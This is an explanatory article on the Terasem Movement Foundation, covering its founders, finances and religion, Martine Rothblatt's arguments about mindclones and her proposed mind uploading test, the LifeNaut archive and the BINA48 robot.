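# Terasem Movement Foundation: mindclones, the BINA48 robot and legal rights for digital persons

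## What is Terasem, who runs it and what does it believe?

Terasem is a small American movement that seeks to extend human life by storing people's minds as data. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, and her wife Bina founded it in the early 2000s. Its supporters believe that software will one day use a detailed enough record of someone's life to bring that person back as a conscious being, who should then be legally recognized as a person. No such software exists yet. Through a few non-profits, the Rothblatts have gathered records of people's lives from the public, commissioned a talking robot in Bina's likeness, staged mock trials over the rights of a conscious computer and started a religion.

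### The founders

Martine Rothblatt worked in satellites before she turned to medicine, and created Sirius Satellite Radio in 1990. She founded a drug company, United Therapeutics, in 1996 after her daughter Jenesis was diagnosed with pulmonary arterial hypertension, which is life-threatening high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The company's annual report for 2025 still lists her as chairperson and chief executive. Inside Philanthropy's donor profile *Martine and Bina Rothblatt* attributes the couple's wealth to the radio and drug businesses. Inside Philanthropy's 2018 article *Not Just Sci-Fi* cites a Forbes estimate of $340 million for Martine's fortune.

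Bina Rothblatt, who worked as a realtor, is president of the Terasem Movement Foundation, and Martine is its treasurer. Their daughter Jenesis is its secretary. Their son Gabriel was for some years a vice president of the foundation's Florida sister organisation and a pastor of the religion.

### Three organisations, now two

The Rothblatts set up Terasem as three legal bodies. Terasem Movement, Inc., incorporated in Florida in 2002, was the educational charity. It held workshops, published journals and ran CyBeRev, an online archive of personal records. Terasem Movement Foundation, Inc. followed in Vermont in 2004, with its own archive, LifeNaut, and later the robot BINA48. Terasem Movement Transreligion, Inc., also formed in 2004, is the religious body.

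The first two merged in 2021. Live Forever Club's *Terasem Movement Foundation (TMF)*, a page on a longevity website, carries a notice that from 1 April that year the two were "joining forces to become one organization" under the foundation's name. Tax filings summarised by the news organisation ProPublica are consistent with this. ProPublica's *Terasem Movement* lists the Florida body's net assets as $3.66 million at the end of 2020 and zero a year later. The Florida body is also no longer on the tax authority's list of exempt organisations. During 2021 the Vermont body's net assets rose from $1.37 million to $5.83 million, according to ProPublica's *Terasem Movement Foundation Inc*. The foundation's own surplus accounts for $0.66 million of that rise. The other $3.80 million is within one per cent of what the Florida body had left to hand over, including its small surplus for 2021.

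On its website, Terasem now lists the Florida body as "dissolved" and divides the work between the two remaining organisations. The foundation, a charity that mainly runs its own programmes instead of making grants (a "private operating foundation"), looks after LifeNaut and BINA48. The Transreligion hosts the journals and is named in the copyright line of Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025). That journal has absorbed an older sister title on nanotechnology, and Terasem had added a first issue for 2026 to the journal's archive by the middle of that year. The reorganisation means that a religious organisation now publishes the movement's scholarly and legal arguments.

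### Mindfiles, mindware and the Terasem Hypotheses

Three terms are central to Terasem's vocabulary. A *mindfile* is a stored digital record of a person's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. *Mindware* is future software that Terasem predicts will turn a mindfile into a working, conscious mind. A *mindclone* is the software mind that would result from running mindware on one person's mindfile.

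A retired schoolteacher could make a mindfile today with ordinary tools by saving forty years of emails, her captioned holiday photographs, hundreds of voice messages and her answers to a long personality questionnaire. Mindware would be a program that reads the mindfile and reconstructs how she thinks, including on matters she never wrote about. If it worked as Terasem expects, the result would be a mindclone that greets her grandson by his nickname, complains about the same politicians and believes it is her. Press accounts sometimes confuse these terms. Inside Philanthropy, for example, used "mindware" to mean the mindfile.

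The file can include almost any information about a person. Bruce Duncan, the foundation's managing director, told Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, that he expected to use motion capture from video, voice recognition, online surveys and psychological tests. He would also include the films, books and music a person likes, because these reveal something about that person's identity and beliefs.

The foundation exists to investigate two claims, called the Terasem Hypotheses. The first is that future mindware may create a conscious analog of a person from a mindfile, meaning sufficiently detailed data about that person. The second is that such an analog can be downloaded into a biological or nanotechnological body and live a life comparable to that of a human born in the usual way. The body might grow from the person's own DNA, so the foundation also stores *biofiles*, which are frozen samples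 of people's cells.

The first hypothesis is true only if a record of outward behaviour contains enough to determine a personality, software can be conscious, and the conscious software resembles the person recorded rather than a plausible stranger with the same memories. The second hypothesis depends on the first and also requires a technology for growing or building bodies. Martine Rothblatt published Terasem's proposed test of the first hypothesis in 2012.

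### The faith

The name joins roots for "earth" and "seed". It comes from Earthseed, a religion founded by a young woman in the *Parable* novels, which the American science-fiction writer Octavia Butler published in the 1990s. Terasem credits the novels with inspiring the movement. The Rothblatts also adopted Earthseed's goal of carrying human life to other worlds. At a Terasem workshop in 2009, on the fortieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, Martine said that "we must get religiously fanatic about galactic colonization", according to *Terasem*, a page on the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco's website, Turing Church.

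Terasem's scripture is *The Truths of Terasem*. Martine wrote the first version, and believers may revise it. Gabriel Rothblatt explained its layout in an interview for *Terasem*, an article in the Florida weekly New Times. The text has six questions with ten points under each. Every point has a six-letter acronym whose letters stand for sub-points, so that a reader can memorize the whole text. Four statements sum it up: life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential.

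Gabriel Rothblatt explained the statements one at a time in *Terasem Movement Transreligion*, a 2014 talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association. In his account, the purpose of life is to create diversity, unity and "joyful immortality". Death is optional because nobody dies so long as enough information about them survives. Such people are in "cybernetic biostasis", a kind of suspended state, until mindware can revive them, if they want to be revived. God is technological because people are making God by building technology that becomes steadily more knowing, powerful, widespread and benevolent. Love is essential because each person's happiness depends on that of others, and God stays incomplete until love connects everyone.

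The statement that death is optional is a religious and much bolder version of the Terasem Hypotheses. Under the hypotheses, future software *may* create an analog of a person, but they leave open whether the analog of a dead schoolteacher would be the schoolteacher. Someone who accepts that death is optional already believes it would be. They have also changed the meaning of "die", since on this view a woman with a good mindfile is not dead even if nobody ever writes the mindware. Turing Church quotes an even bolder line from the *Truths*, according to which "souls of our ancestors come back to life" through emulation of their lives and surroundings. Prisco reads it as hope even for people who left behind no mindfile and no preserved brain.

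"Transreligion" means a religion that transcends and includes the others. New Times reported that Martine told a sympathetic congregation, "We are the forest, and all religions are trees in the forest." The Rothblatts present Terasem as something Christians or Muslims could add to their existing faith. Gabriel Rothblatt sees the idea as close to secularism. In his view, anyone who works for Terasem's goals is already Terasem and need not join. He dislikes the word "church", though the organisation has registered as one with the US tax authority.

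He sorts its rituals into uploading, networking and meditation. Uploading means recording one's life, such as by keeping a journal or telling stories, so for a believer, filling a mindfile is a devotional practice as well as a contribution to an experiment. He was delighted to discover that Wilford Woodruff, a nineteenth-century president of the Mormon church, had kept a diary for sixty-three years. Networking means meeting and spreading the word, and meditation includes prayer and kundalini yoga.

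Followers gather at 10 a.m. on the tenth of each month and have a holiday every quarter. When New Times spoke to Gabriel, around 2015, Terasem had an "ashram" in Melbourne Beach, Florida, and another in Bristol, Vermont. Sessions opened with music, followed by a reading of half a chapter of the *Truths*, a discussion and usually yoga. Prisco now attends by Zoom and describes Terasem as "small but growing". Between December 2024 and June 2025, Swami G published ten pieces in *Swami G's Homilies*, an online newsletter for the community, including a sonnet to Terasem written by ChatGPT. Seven of the ten appeared on the tenth of a month.

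### Money and staff

Seven Days reported that Duncan was the foundation's sole employee and that its office, above a three-car garage in Lincoln, Vermont, ran on solar and geothermal power. In the filings that ProPublica summarises, he is the only paid officer, receiving $64,415 in 2024, while the Rothblatts and the other directors are unpaid.

| Year | Contributions received | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
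|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,001,564 | $192,357 | $1,864,461 |
| 2017 | $0 | $147,053 | $1,771,332 |
| 2018 | $9,843 | $205,618 | $1,638,114 |
| 2019 | $97 | $163,476 | $1,520,441 |
| 2020 | $250 | $174,139 | $1,370,896 |
| 2021 | $951,993 | $327,077 | $5,827,378 |
| 2022 | $158,761 | $531,147 | $5,473,680 |
| 2023 | $131,848 | $420,931 | $5,218,736 |
| 2024 | $142,246 | $451,908 | $4,947,965 |

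The foundation received no contributions from 2011 to 2015 and lived off its investments. Donors gave it roughly $2.4 million between 2011 and 2024, more than four fifths of it in 2016 and 2021. Contributions to the Florida body also peaked in 2016, at $1.08 million. ProPublica's summaries do not name the donors, but everyone who has described the funding attributes it to the founders. Gabriel told New Times that Martine paid 99.5 per cent of the religion's costs. Duncan told Inside Philanthropy in 2018 that the foundation had so far relied on the Rothblatts and that he was trying to bring in outside donors. He was raising money for BINA48's upkeep through a campaign that would give at least half its proceeds to assistive technology for veterans. Any large sum the campaign raised does not appear in the foundation's accounts, which show contributions of $9,843 that year and $97 the next.

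Since the merger, the foundation has taken in between $130,000 and $160,000 a year. The Florida body used to receive about as much, so the same regular gift may now go to the foundation. The foundation spends much more than it takes in, and lost an average of $293,000 a year from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, its reserves would last about seventeen years. LifeNaut promises to keep cell samples forever, so it depends on the Rothblatts, or their heirs, continuing to pay.

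United Therapeutics is separate from the couple's own giving, and its links to Terasem are through people. Martine runs the company, and her pay from it has added to the fortune that supports Terasem. Gabriel gave up his work as a pastor for an hourly job managing properties at the company. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known advocates of digital immortality, sits on its board, and Quartr's *United Therapeutics (UTHR) Proxy filing summary* (2026) lists him and Martine among the nominees for another term. Neither Duncan nor Gabriel mentioned company money when they explained who pays for Terasem, but the filings don't name donors, so a corporate gift can't be ruled out.

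### Cryonics, transhumanism and film

Terasem developed among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, especially ageing and death. Many of them, including Martine and Bina, have also put their hopes in cryonics, the practice of preserving the newly dead at very low temperatures in case later medicine can revive them. In the speech that New Times reported, Martine said she and Bina had been signed up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, for "well over a decade".

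People in this circle see mindfiles and cryonics as two ways to guard against permanent death. Fred Chamberlain, who co-founded Alcor with his wife Linda, chose both. Giulio Prisco, in *The Turing Church of Transcendent Engineering*, another talk to Mormon transhumanists, recalled that Chamberlain's body is at Alcor and that he had spent much of his time building a mindfile, which Terasem's sites now hold. The Chamberlains also recorded a 101-episode podcast explaining the *Truths*. Cryonics also recurs in the early volumes of Terasem's journal, where lawyers discussed trusts for people in biostasis and Loraine Rhodes, later the Florida organization's last paid officer, argued for autopsies that spare the brain for freezing.

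Prisco formally joined Terasem in 2011 and has helped organise its colloquia since 2020. He says openly that he cares less about cryonics and mindclones than about space settlement and the movement's cosmic theology, so even someone closely involved in Terasem may not treat the hypotheses as their main interest.

Terasem's film arm made the science-fiction thriller *2B: The Era of Flesh Is Over* (2009) and worked with Kurzweil on a 2010 screen version of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Duncan told Inside Philanthropy that Martine Rothblatt, as a lawyer and a transgender woman, wanted *2B* to explore how people discriminate against a being that is "based on us but not quite us".

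## What is a mindclone, and how could anyone tell that it was the same person?

Terasem expects a mindclone to *be* the person it was made from. Most of the reasoning for this claim comes from Martine Rothblatt. She gave an early version in a 2006 lecture at Stanford University, which Terasem printed that year as "On Genes, Bemes, and Conscious Things", and a fuller version in her book *Virtually Human* (2014).

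### From bemes to a mindclone

The argument starts from the idea that a self is the whole pattern of a person's *bemes*. Rothblatt (2006) coined the word for units of "beingness", such as a smile, a streak of paranoia, the memory of a first bike ride or a love of lasagna. Memes, the ideas and habits that spread through a culture, mean much the same to everyone who picks them up, whereas bemes are particular to one person. Nobody has worked out how to count them. Rothblatt thought there were millions, then wrote a page later that she did not know, and suggested a "Human Benome Project" to find out. Two laboratories can compare the chemical sequence of a gene, but the beme is so far only a metaphor, with no rule for deciding whether a love of lasagna is one beme or forty.

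Rothblatt next argued that a computer can sample the pattern. She pointed to Gordon Bell, a Microsoft researcher who was storing his letters, photographs and home movies at about a gigabyte a month. At that rate he would need 83 years to fill a terabyte, so she inferred that a vast number of bemes takes up little space.

Software can then run what the computer has stored. Rothblatt argued that the material a mind runs on, which she calls its substrate, matters no more to bemes than race does to genes. In a passage of *Virtually Human* that Hiscott quoted in the Daily Dot, mindware adjusts its thinking and feeling to match the mindfile, like the sliders in editing software. Rothblatt wrote in *What is Mindware?* that where data is missing, the program interpolates, guesses and borrows from the person's social and cultural background. The retired schoolteacher's mindclone would therefore hold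 some opinions that she held and some that retired schoolteachers usually hold, and it might be unable to tell them apart.

The last step is the claim that the mindclone continues the person. In *What Are Mindclones?* (2009), Rothblatt argues that people who call a mindclone a mere copy have confused a person with a body, and that a mind can be in two places at once, as a voice can over the telephone. In *How can a mindclone be an exact copy of a person's mind?* (2011), she asked not for an exact copy but only for the same core memories and a similar pattern of forgetting. If recordings show that a man recalls last week's sports scores in detail and last month's only roughly, mindware can work out how fast he forgets sport and forget at the same rate. This standard is reasonable, since people lose most of their own memories too, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a mindclone's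 mistakes can always pass as ordinary forgetting.

### Copying behaviour or copying a brain

Many people who hope to upload minds would instead use whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan the structure of a brain and simulate it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, described two routes to a non-biological mind: replacing the brain part by part, or scanning it and loading the result into a computer. Both start from the brain itself, so an engineer would not have to know what the schoolteacher thought of her grandson. Copying her brain would also copy the wiring behind her thoughts. Mindware must infer her mind from what she said and did, using only her letters and recordings.

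In *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (2010), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth argues that memory, skill and personality lie in the patterning of neural circuits, so the brain is the sensible thing to preserve. Even Alexey Turchin, who encourages people to collect data about themselves, calls doing so "plan C" in *Digital Immortality*, after life extension and cryonics.

Rothblatt replies that engineers can reproduce what a thing does without copying how it is built. In Terasem Movement's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2008), she wrote that people thought flight required feathers until the Wright brothers flew without them, and that neurons may be no more necessary to consciousness. The analogy doesn't fully support her claim, because nobody can observe that a program is conscious the way they can see that an aeroplane is flying. The Wright brothers also reproduced flight in general,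 whereas a mindclone is meant to be a particular person.

Emulation has a clearer target but is much further from reach than a mindfile, which a person can start today. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, six MIT researchers discuss the process, which the institute still calls hypothetical. Emulation would require a map of tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is not yet a working simulation.

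### Are a few traits enough?

Rothblatt thinks that mindware could start with surprisingly little information. Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Scoring each trait from −100 to +100 would give 201 possible scores per trait and 201⁵, or about 328 billion, possible personalities. That is about forty for every person alive, so she concludes that one of them would fit each person very well. Mindware would then add details from the mindfile, as a police sketch artist picks a basic face before drawing in a scar.

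Even a short list of traits allows many combinations. There are (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 10,626 ways to choose 4 traits out of 24. Yes-or-no questions can distinguish even more people, because each well-chosen question halves the number of candidates. About 33 answers are enough to identify one person among 8 billion, since 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion.

This arithmetic is about telling people apart. A passport number also identifies one person, but nobody could rebuild her from it, because it refers to someone who already exists without recording what she is like. Once the schoolteacher is dead, the 33 answers no longer match any living person, and they don't contain her sense of humour or what she would do if her sister asked for money.

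Some people would still share one of the 328 billion personalities. If each of 8 billion people were equally likely to have any of them, around 190 million would have exactly the same scores as someone else. Real scores cluster around the average, so the true number would be much higher.

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a well-known technical roadmap for brain emulation, tried to estimate how much information it would take to rebuild a mind in *How many persons can there be* (2012). He assumed that a tenth of a brain's million billion connections could differ without changing who the person was. Picking out the right brain would still take about 20 petabits, or 20 million billion bits. Speech carries only a few bits a second, and even at 10,000 useful bits a second, a recorder would need 63,377 years to collect enough. Recording everything the schoolteacher saw and heard would not be enough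 either, because the same experiences would shape two babies with different brains differently.

Sandberg may be greatly overestimating how much of a brain is personal. The essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, suggests that most of a brain does what every human brain does, such as seeing and moving. If so, a good generic model of a human being might need only a small set of corrections to match a particular person. Twin studies attribute about half the variation in measured traits to genes, and the genetic differences between two people may fit into a few megabytes. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments to estimate that people retain a few billion bits over a lifetime, or a few hundred megabytes. Gwern adds that he felt horror, and then laughed, when a small language model trained on years of chat logs imitated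 him.

By Gwern's figures, someone who typed through every waking moment would leave about 22 gigabytes of text. That is more than enough if the personal part of a mind takes up hundreds of megabytes, but far too little if it takes up the 8,000 terabytes that the roadmap gives for a brain modelled neuron by neuron. Language models can imitate living people with some success, which is some evidence for the smaller figure. But the file must also capture what is personal, and forty years of emails consist mostly of pleasantries, which reveal little about the person who wrote them.

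### The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment

In July 2007 Rothblatt presented to a Terasem workshop a test of whether software built from a person's mindfile was the same person. Two psychologists would each interview the living person for 25 hours over a year, and two more would do the same with the software. If the psychologists then compared notes and agreed, with a probability above 80 per cent, that they had met the same consciousness, the software would count as a continuation of the person.

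Rothblatt took the 80 per cent threshold from the Self-Consciousness Scale, a questionnaire that measures how much people dwell on their feelings and on the impression they make. People who retake it tend to get similar scores, with a reliability of 0.79 for its private part and 0.84 for its public part, and she read this as a roughly 80 per cent chance of getting the same score twice. The threshold is a guess, because a reliability is a correlation, not a probability, and the scale doesn't measure whether someone has feelings at all.

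The revised experiment in *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment* (2012) is designed to disprove the null hypothesis that mindware *cannot* turn a mindfile into a consciousness comparable to the original person's. A donor fills a mindfile, and programmers, perhaps decades later, run mindware on it. A panel of psychologists interviews the software for a year, knowing that it is software, and compares its findings with the mindfile. If the panel judges the two comparable, the null hypothesis is rejected. Rothblatt left the parameters of that judgement open, including how similar the two must be. She also dropped the interviews with the living person, so the experiment can go ahead after the donor's death.

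The year of interviews comes from the "real life test" that doctors used before gender reassignment surgery. In Rothblatt's account, two psychologists each had to spend 25 hours with a patient over a year and confirm that the wish to change sex was persistent. She saw moving from flesh to software as a somewhat similar change, and in both cases outsiders have to judge an inner state by talking to someone. But the psychologists only had to judge whether a patient's wish would last. They could assume that the patient was conscious, which interviewers can't assume about a mindclone.

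### Would the experiment work?

Rothblatt concedes that the panel would compare the software with a record instead of a person. Suppose the schoolteacher regretted her marriage but never wrote about the regret. A mindclone that had somehow recovered it would seem to be mistaken, because only one without the regret would match the file perfectly.

She also concedes that the experiment has no ethics committee and no consent from the software mind. Donors can agree in advance to their own revival, and Terasem asked them to do so for its CyBeRev archive. But the mindclone would be the one interviewed for a year, so the donor's consent would count as its own only if the two were the same person, which the experiment is meant to determine.

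The panel would exclude psychologists who deny that software can be conscious, but not those who believe that any fluent program is. There is a case for excluding both, since each group would return the same verdict whatever the software did. Excluding only the sceptics biases the panel towards a positive result, as does telling the judges what they are talking to. A fairer panel would read anonymous transcripts, some from the mindclone, some from mindclones of other people and some from an actor who had studied the file. If the actor passed as often as the mindclone, the verdict would be weak evidence.

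The most serious flaw is that the psychologists would judge the finished mindware against the same mindfile used to tune it, which is like examining a pupil on the questions he revised from. Rothblatt expects the mindware to hold thousands of mock conversations, compare them with real ones in the mindfile and adjust itself until nobody can tell the difference. The 2008 version adds another problem. Programmers would revise any candidate that showed no sign of autonomy and try again until one gave the impression of autonomy.

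Testing on held-back data would solve part of this problem. Terasem could seal some of the schoolteacher's letters before anyone tuned the program, then ask the mindclone what she had written to her sister about moving house. Sealing her last five years of letters would be better than sealing a random tenth of the file, because people repeat themselves and the program could pick up the contents of the sealed letters from the rest. If the mindclone failed and the programmers revised it, they would need fresh letters for the next test. Passing would be a remarkable result, because it would show that the mindclone could predict a person, though only the side of her that went into letters. The mindclone could also predict that she was sad without being sad itself.

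*Virtually Human* proposes a test that involves the living person, according to a review in The Escapist. A "cyberpsychologist" would lead a year-long process to confirm that a mindclone and its biological original were the same mind. This test would not depend on the record, but it would work only for people who are still alive to take part. The reviewer complained that the book often dismisses the hard questions it raises.

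### Two mindclones from one file

Suppose the schoolteacher's mindclone passes every test, and a technician then starts a second one from the same file. Both remember her classroom and believe they are her. Strictly speaking, they cannot both be right, because if each were the same person as the schoolteacher, they would be the same person as each other, yet one can be learning Portuguese while the other sits idle. The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such cases at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

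Rothblatt accepts that one person can be in several places at once. In an article on the website of IEET, a transhumanist think tank, she compares identity to a "fuzzy cloud" that covers every place where someone's memories, mannerisms and values are. Normally a mindclone and its original would stay in step by updating a shared mindfile. She argues that they would remain one person even if they stopped, just as a friend who has spent ten years in Ethiopia and then ten in China is changed but still recognisable. The comparison does not quite fit, because the friend remembers both decades, while a mindclone and its original would not remember what the other did after they stopped sharing updates.

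Rothblatt's view holds if a person is like an essay, which stays the same essay however many copies exist. It is harder to accept when the copy is of oneself. Audience members have asked Rothblatt whether she would agree to be killed in favour of her mindclone. She replied that, "save for the trauma of the killing", she would be no worse off if the mindclone had a body as good as hers.

Terasem could take a more modest position based on Parfit's own conclusion. He held that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right links to you through memory, character and intention, even if that person is not strictly identical to you. Two people can both have those links, so the schoolteacher could have good reason to welcome her mindclones even if neither was her. The gaps that mindware had filled by guesswork would still count against them, since those parts of their minds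 would not come from her.

### Imitation without experience

A mindclone could also have no experiences. Nextgov's *Could We All Have Cyber Doppelgängers in the Future?* (2015) reported that Rothblatt herself had asked whether a cyber human would be just "a fancy digital puppet". Her usual answer is that people face the same uncertainty about each other. She cannot look into her wife's mind, but what Bina says and does convinces her that Bina loves her. Rothblatt (2008), in *Are we Transbemans yet?*, borrowed a judge's remark about pornography, "I know it when I see it", and suggested that board-certified psychologists could recognise consciousness in the same way.

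But Bina has a human brain, and nobody designed her to pass for someone who loves. Programmers would have tuned a mindclone to produce the signs the psychologists were looking for, which makes those signs much weaker evidence. The philosopher Alexander Pruss, in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, treats building a robot that passes psychological tests as a technological question, and asks separately whether it would be a person.

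Even someone who thinks a simulated brain would be conscious can doubt that a mindclone would be. The usual argument for the simulation is that consciousness depends on how a system is organised inside. Brain emulation copies that organisation, but mindware copies only the behaviour that results from it. Two programs can give the same answers by quite different steps, so a mindclone could talk like the schoolteacher even if its internal processes were nothing like hers.

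David Pearce, a British transhumanist philosopher, rejects both methods. He spoke at Terasem's colloquium in December 2025. The AI model Claude drafted most of the summary that Terasem published, and Giulio Prisco edited it. Pearce's argument concerns "phenomenal binding". A brain has 86 billion neurons, yet someone watching a dog bark has a single experience of a barking dog, not billions of fragments. Pearce knows of no way an ordinary digital computer could unite the fragments. He therefore thinks that today's AI systems are "digital zombies" and that even an emulated brain would have no unified experience. Gregory Stock, another speaker, and others asked how anyone could tell whether a machine that passed every test was conscious. Pearce answered that its behaviour could not settle the question, and that it would take something like a direct link between the machine and a mind known to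 be conscious.

The lack of a known mechanism is a weak reason to think that none exists, especially since scientists don't agree on how neurons do the binding either. Pearce suspects that quantum effects in the brain do it. He admits that this is a conjecture with strong arguments against it, and proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. His point about behaviour does not depend on the physics, and it counts directly against a test based on interviews.

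Critics of Terasem also object that a mindfile stored on a disk is not a running mind. Rothblatt's definitions allow for this, since a mindclone exists only when mindware runs. In the 2006 lecture, however, Rothblatt also proposed counting an entity as alive for "as long as its bemes remain in organized form", which would include a file that nobody runs. The objection counts against that definition and against the religion's belief that death is optional, but not against the first Terasem Hypothesis.

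A related worry is that the schoolteacher's stream of experience ends when she dies, and a program started thirty years later may not resume it. Rothblatt could answer that a general anaesthetic also interrupts experience, but the patient wakes up with the same brain, while the mindclone would have only the schoolteacher's papers.

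## What have LifeNaut and BINA48 produced?

Terasem cannot run its mind uploading experiment without mindware, but it already has the LifeNaut archive and the BINA48 robot.

### Filling a mindfile

A LifeNaut account is free. The retired schoolteacher could upload her diaries, photographs, videos and voice recordings, add notes to them, and choose whether to keep them private, share them with friends or make them public. The site would also turn a photograph of her into an avatar that speaks and, according to Seven Days, can "learn" from its conversations with her. People can also make mindfiles of others. In *Bina48* (2015), an article in the Vermont student newspaper The Middlebury Campus, Duncan mentioned a group that had made one of Abraham Lincoln.

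Duncan and another developer, Matt Stevenson, finished merging Terasem's older archive, CyBeRev, into LifeNaut in 2024. They also brought over a set of long personality questionnaires by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. Ruben Novoa, an Argentinian neuroradiologist and vice president of the Transreligion, described the merger in Terasem's journal the following year. He also wrote that "no true MindWare currently exists".

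Novoa thinks a strong mindfile takes about five years at twenty minutes a day, or roughly 600 hours. He recommends including contributions from friends and relatives, and choosing short clips of ordinary moods and gestures over holiday footage. He is unsure what to do about painful memories. If the schoolteacher leaves out her unhappy marriage, her mindclone may be more cheerful than she was, but if she includes it, other people may read about it.

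The foundation also sells a $99 kit for collecting cells from the inside of the cheek. The user posts the sample back, and Duncan stores it in liquid nitrogen. Terasem introduced these biofiles in 2010. Duncan stresses that the foundation does not clone anyone. A biofile cannot replace a mindfile, because cheek cells hold no memories.

LifeNaut users can also have Terasem broadcast their mindfiles into space by radio. Duncan reasons that if an asteroid destroyed the Earth, "your information will still be out there". The broadcasts are a poor backup, because the signals are weak and spread out without being aimed at anything in particular. They would reach the nearest star system in about four years, but every doubling of the distance cuts their strength to a quarter. An alien would need an enormous antenna, pointing the right way at the right moment, and would then have to work out how to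 read a video file. Nobody on Earth could ever retrieve the broadcast, because nothing can overtake a radio signal.

### How many mindfiles are there?

The Addison Independent's *Robot blurs biological boundaries* (2012) reported more than 20,000 LifeNaut users. Seven Days reported 30,000 in October 2013, and The Middlebury Campus reported more than 47,000 two years later, the most recent dated count.

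These figures include everyone who signed up, which takes minutes. Peter Sillen, who directed a documentary about the Rothblatts, said in Science & Film's *BINA48 Meets ChatGPT in LOVE MACHINA* that he had opened an account to see what the site was like and hadn't really gone further. He counts as one user, the same as anybody who has put in Novoa's 600 hours. Terasem could show how many people have gone further by publishing the number of accounts that hold, say, a hundred pages of text.

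In early 2012 the foundation held about 20 biofiles (DNA samples), or one for every thousand users, which suggests that few users were strongly committed. But the programme was only about two years old, and many people willing to upload a diary might not want to send their cells to Vermont.

### What a questionnaire can hold

Bainbridge's questionnaires are the most systematic part of the archive. They can cover things the schoolteacher would never have put in an email, but they record very little information compared with a memory.

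In 2012 a team supported by the foundation tried his approach in an Android app. The app used 100 statements from an existing personality test, such as "Have a vivid imagination". With a single tap on a grid, people rated both how well a statement described them and how good a quality it was. The team collected complete answers from 5,081 people in the United States.

The scale ran from 1 to 8. If both sides of the grid had eight steps, each tap marked one of 64 squares, which is 6 bits of information. Answers to all 100 statements come to 600 bits, or 75 bytes, about as much as a short sentence. Answers to 100,000 statements would take up 75 kilobytes, thousands of times less than the few hundred megabytes that Landauer estimated people retain over a lifetime.

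The real information content is lower still, because people answer related statements in similar ways. Bainbridge ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, and fifteen factors passed the usual threshold. People also describe themselves as they would like to be. Those who said they had a rich vocabulary tended to think having one was good (a correlation of 0.64). Bainbridge notes that such correlations may reflect deserved self-esteem or arrogance.

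He has since tried using the answers to make a chatbot speak for one of the respondents. He describes in Terasem's journal in 2026 how he picked someone who claimed 44 of the 100 traits very strongly. He entered the statements into ChatGPT and asked it to describe its own personality, and it described a sociable, patient and compassionate person. When he asked how it would respond to being called neurotic, it gave a calm answer about self-reflection.

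Bainbridge warns that ChatGPT also draws on other material, so its replies may not be authentic expressions of the respondent. He could have tested this by holding back half of the person's ratings and asking ChatGPT to predict them. To show that the personal data was useful, he would also have needed to check that these predictions were more accurate than always guessing the average answer, which would be right fairly often.

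### How BINA48 works

Martine Rothblatt commissioned BINA48 in 2007 for $127,000, according to Seven Days. David Hanson, a former Disney designer whose company, Hanson Robotics, makes robots with realistic faces, built it. Dallas's D Magazine reports that the robot was assembled on the dining-room table of Hanson's home in Plano, Texas, and that his mother designed the skin technology.

BINA48, which Hanson finished in 2010, is a head and shoulders on a stand. Thirty-two motors move a rubbery skin called Frubber to make 64 facial gestures. The robot has cameras in its eyes and software that recognises the faces of regular visitors. It cannot sense touch or temperature.

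People connected with the project have explained the name BINA48 in different ways. In Publika's *Building Consciousness in BINA48* (2019), Duncan said it stands for "Breakthrough Intelligence via Neural Architecture", with the 48 referring to 48 exaflops, or 48 billion billion calculations a second, and 48 exabytes of memory. The robot has never come close to either, and he calls the name aspirational. GQ's *Robots Say the Damnedest Things* (2011) says Bina was 48 when work began. Terasem also used the name for a fictional computer in its mock trials.

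The robot originally chose among stored answers. Commercial dictation software turned a visitor's speech into text, and the program then estimated how likely each answer was to suit the conversation. A recollection of Bina's childhood, for example, had a high score for the topic "childhood". When an exchange went well, the program became more likely to make similar choices again. Duncan told the Addison Independent that a human had written everything the robot said, but that nobody had decided in advance which lines it would choose.

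BINA48's answers came from Bina's mindfile, material about being a robot, and the internet. A Seven Days reporter who interviewed it in 2013 got all three kinds of answer. Asked about pets, it talked about "the doodles", the Rothblatts' dogs. Asked about friends, it described itself as a "friend robot". Asked about Angelina Jolie, it gave her date of birth. But when the reporter asked for its happiest memory, it replied that the question was either too complex or too simple.

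### How much of it is Bina?

The mindfile came from interviews with Bina Rothblatt, but accounts differ on how long they lasted. Mental Floss' *Humanoid Robot Thinks Taking Over The World Isn’t Worth the Effort* gives 20 hours, The Middlebury Campus almost 80, and Seven Days more than 100. Even the longest figure is about a sixth of the time Novoa recommends.

Duncan told Publika that BINA48 was "like 85% of Bina the human". He did not say how he got that number, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured it. Bina herself would be the best judge, but by his count she had interacted with the robot only seven or eight times in ten years.

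Some of its personality certainly came from elsewhere. Jon Ronson, the British journalist who wrote the GQ article, asked the robot for its favourite book, and it named *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which is about minds and mathematics and is popular with programmers. He suspected that a Hanson employee had supplied that answer. Duncan confirmed that the company's staff had been allowed to influence the robot, and compared them to extra parents.

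Ronson's own interviews contain even clearer evidence. Before he met BINA48, he spoke to Zeno, a Hanson robot with a boy's face, which told him, "I am feeling a bit confused. Do you ever get that way?" In a recording of his later visit to Vermont, which Radiolab (2011) broadcast, BINA48 uses exactly the same words. It was a stock line that Hanson's robots shared, though a listener could easily have taken it for a moment of vulnerability from Bina's digital double.

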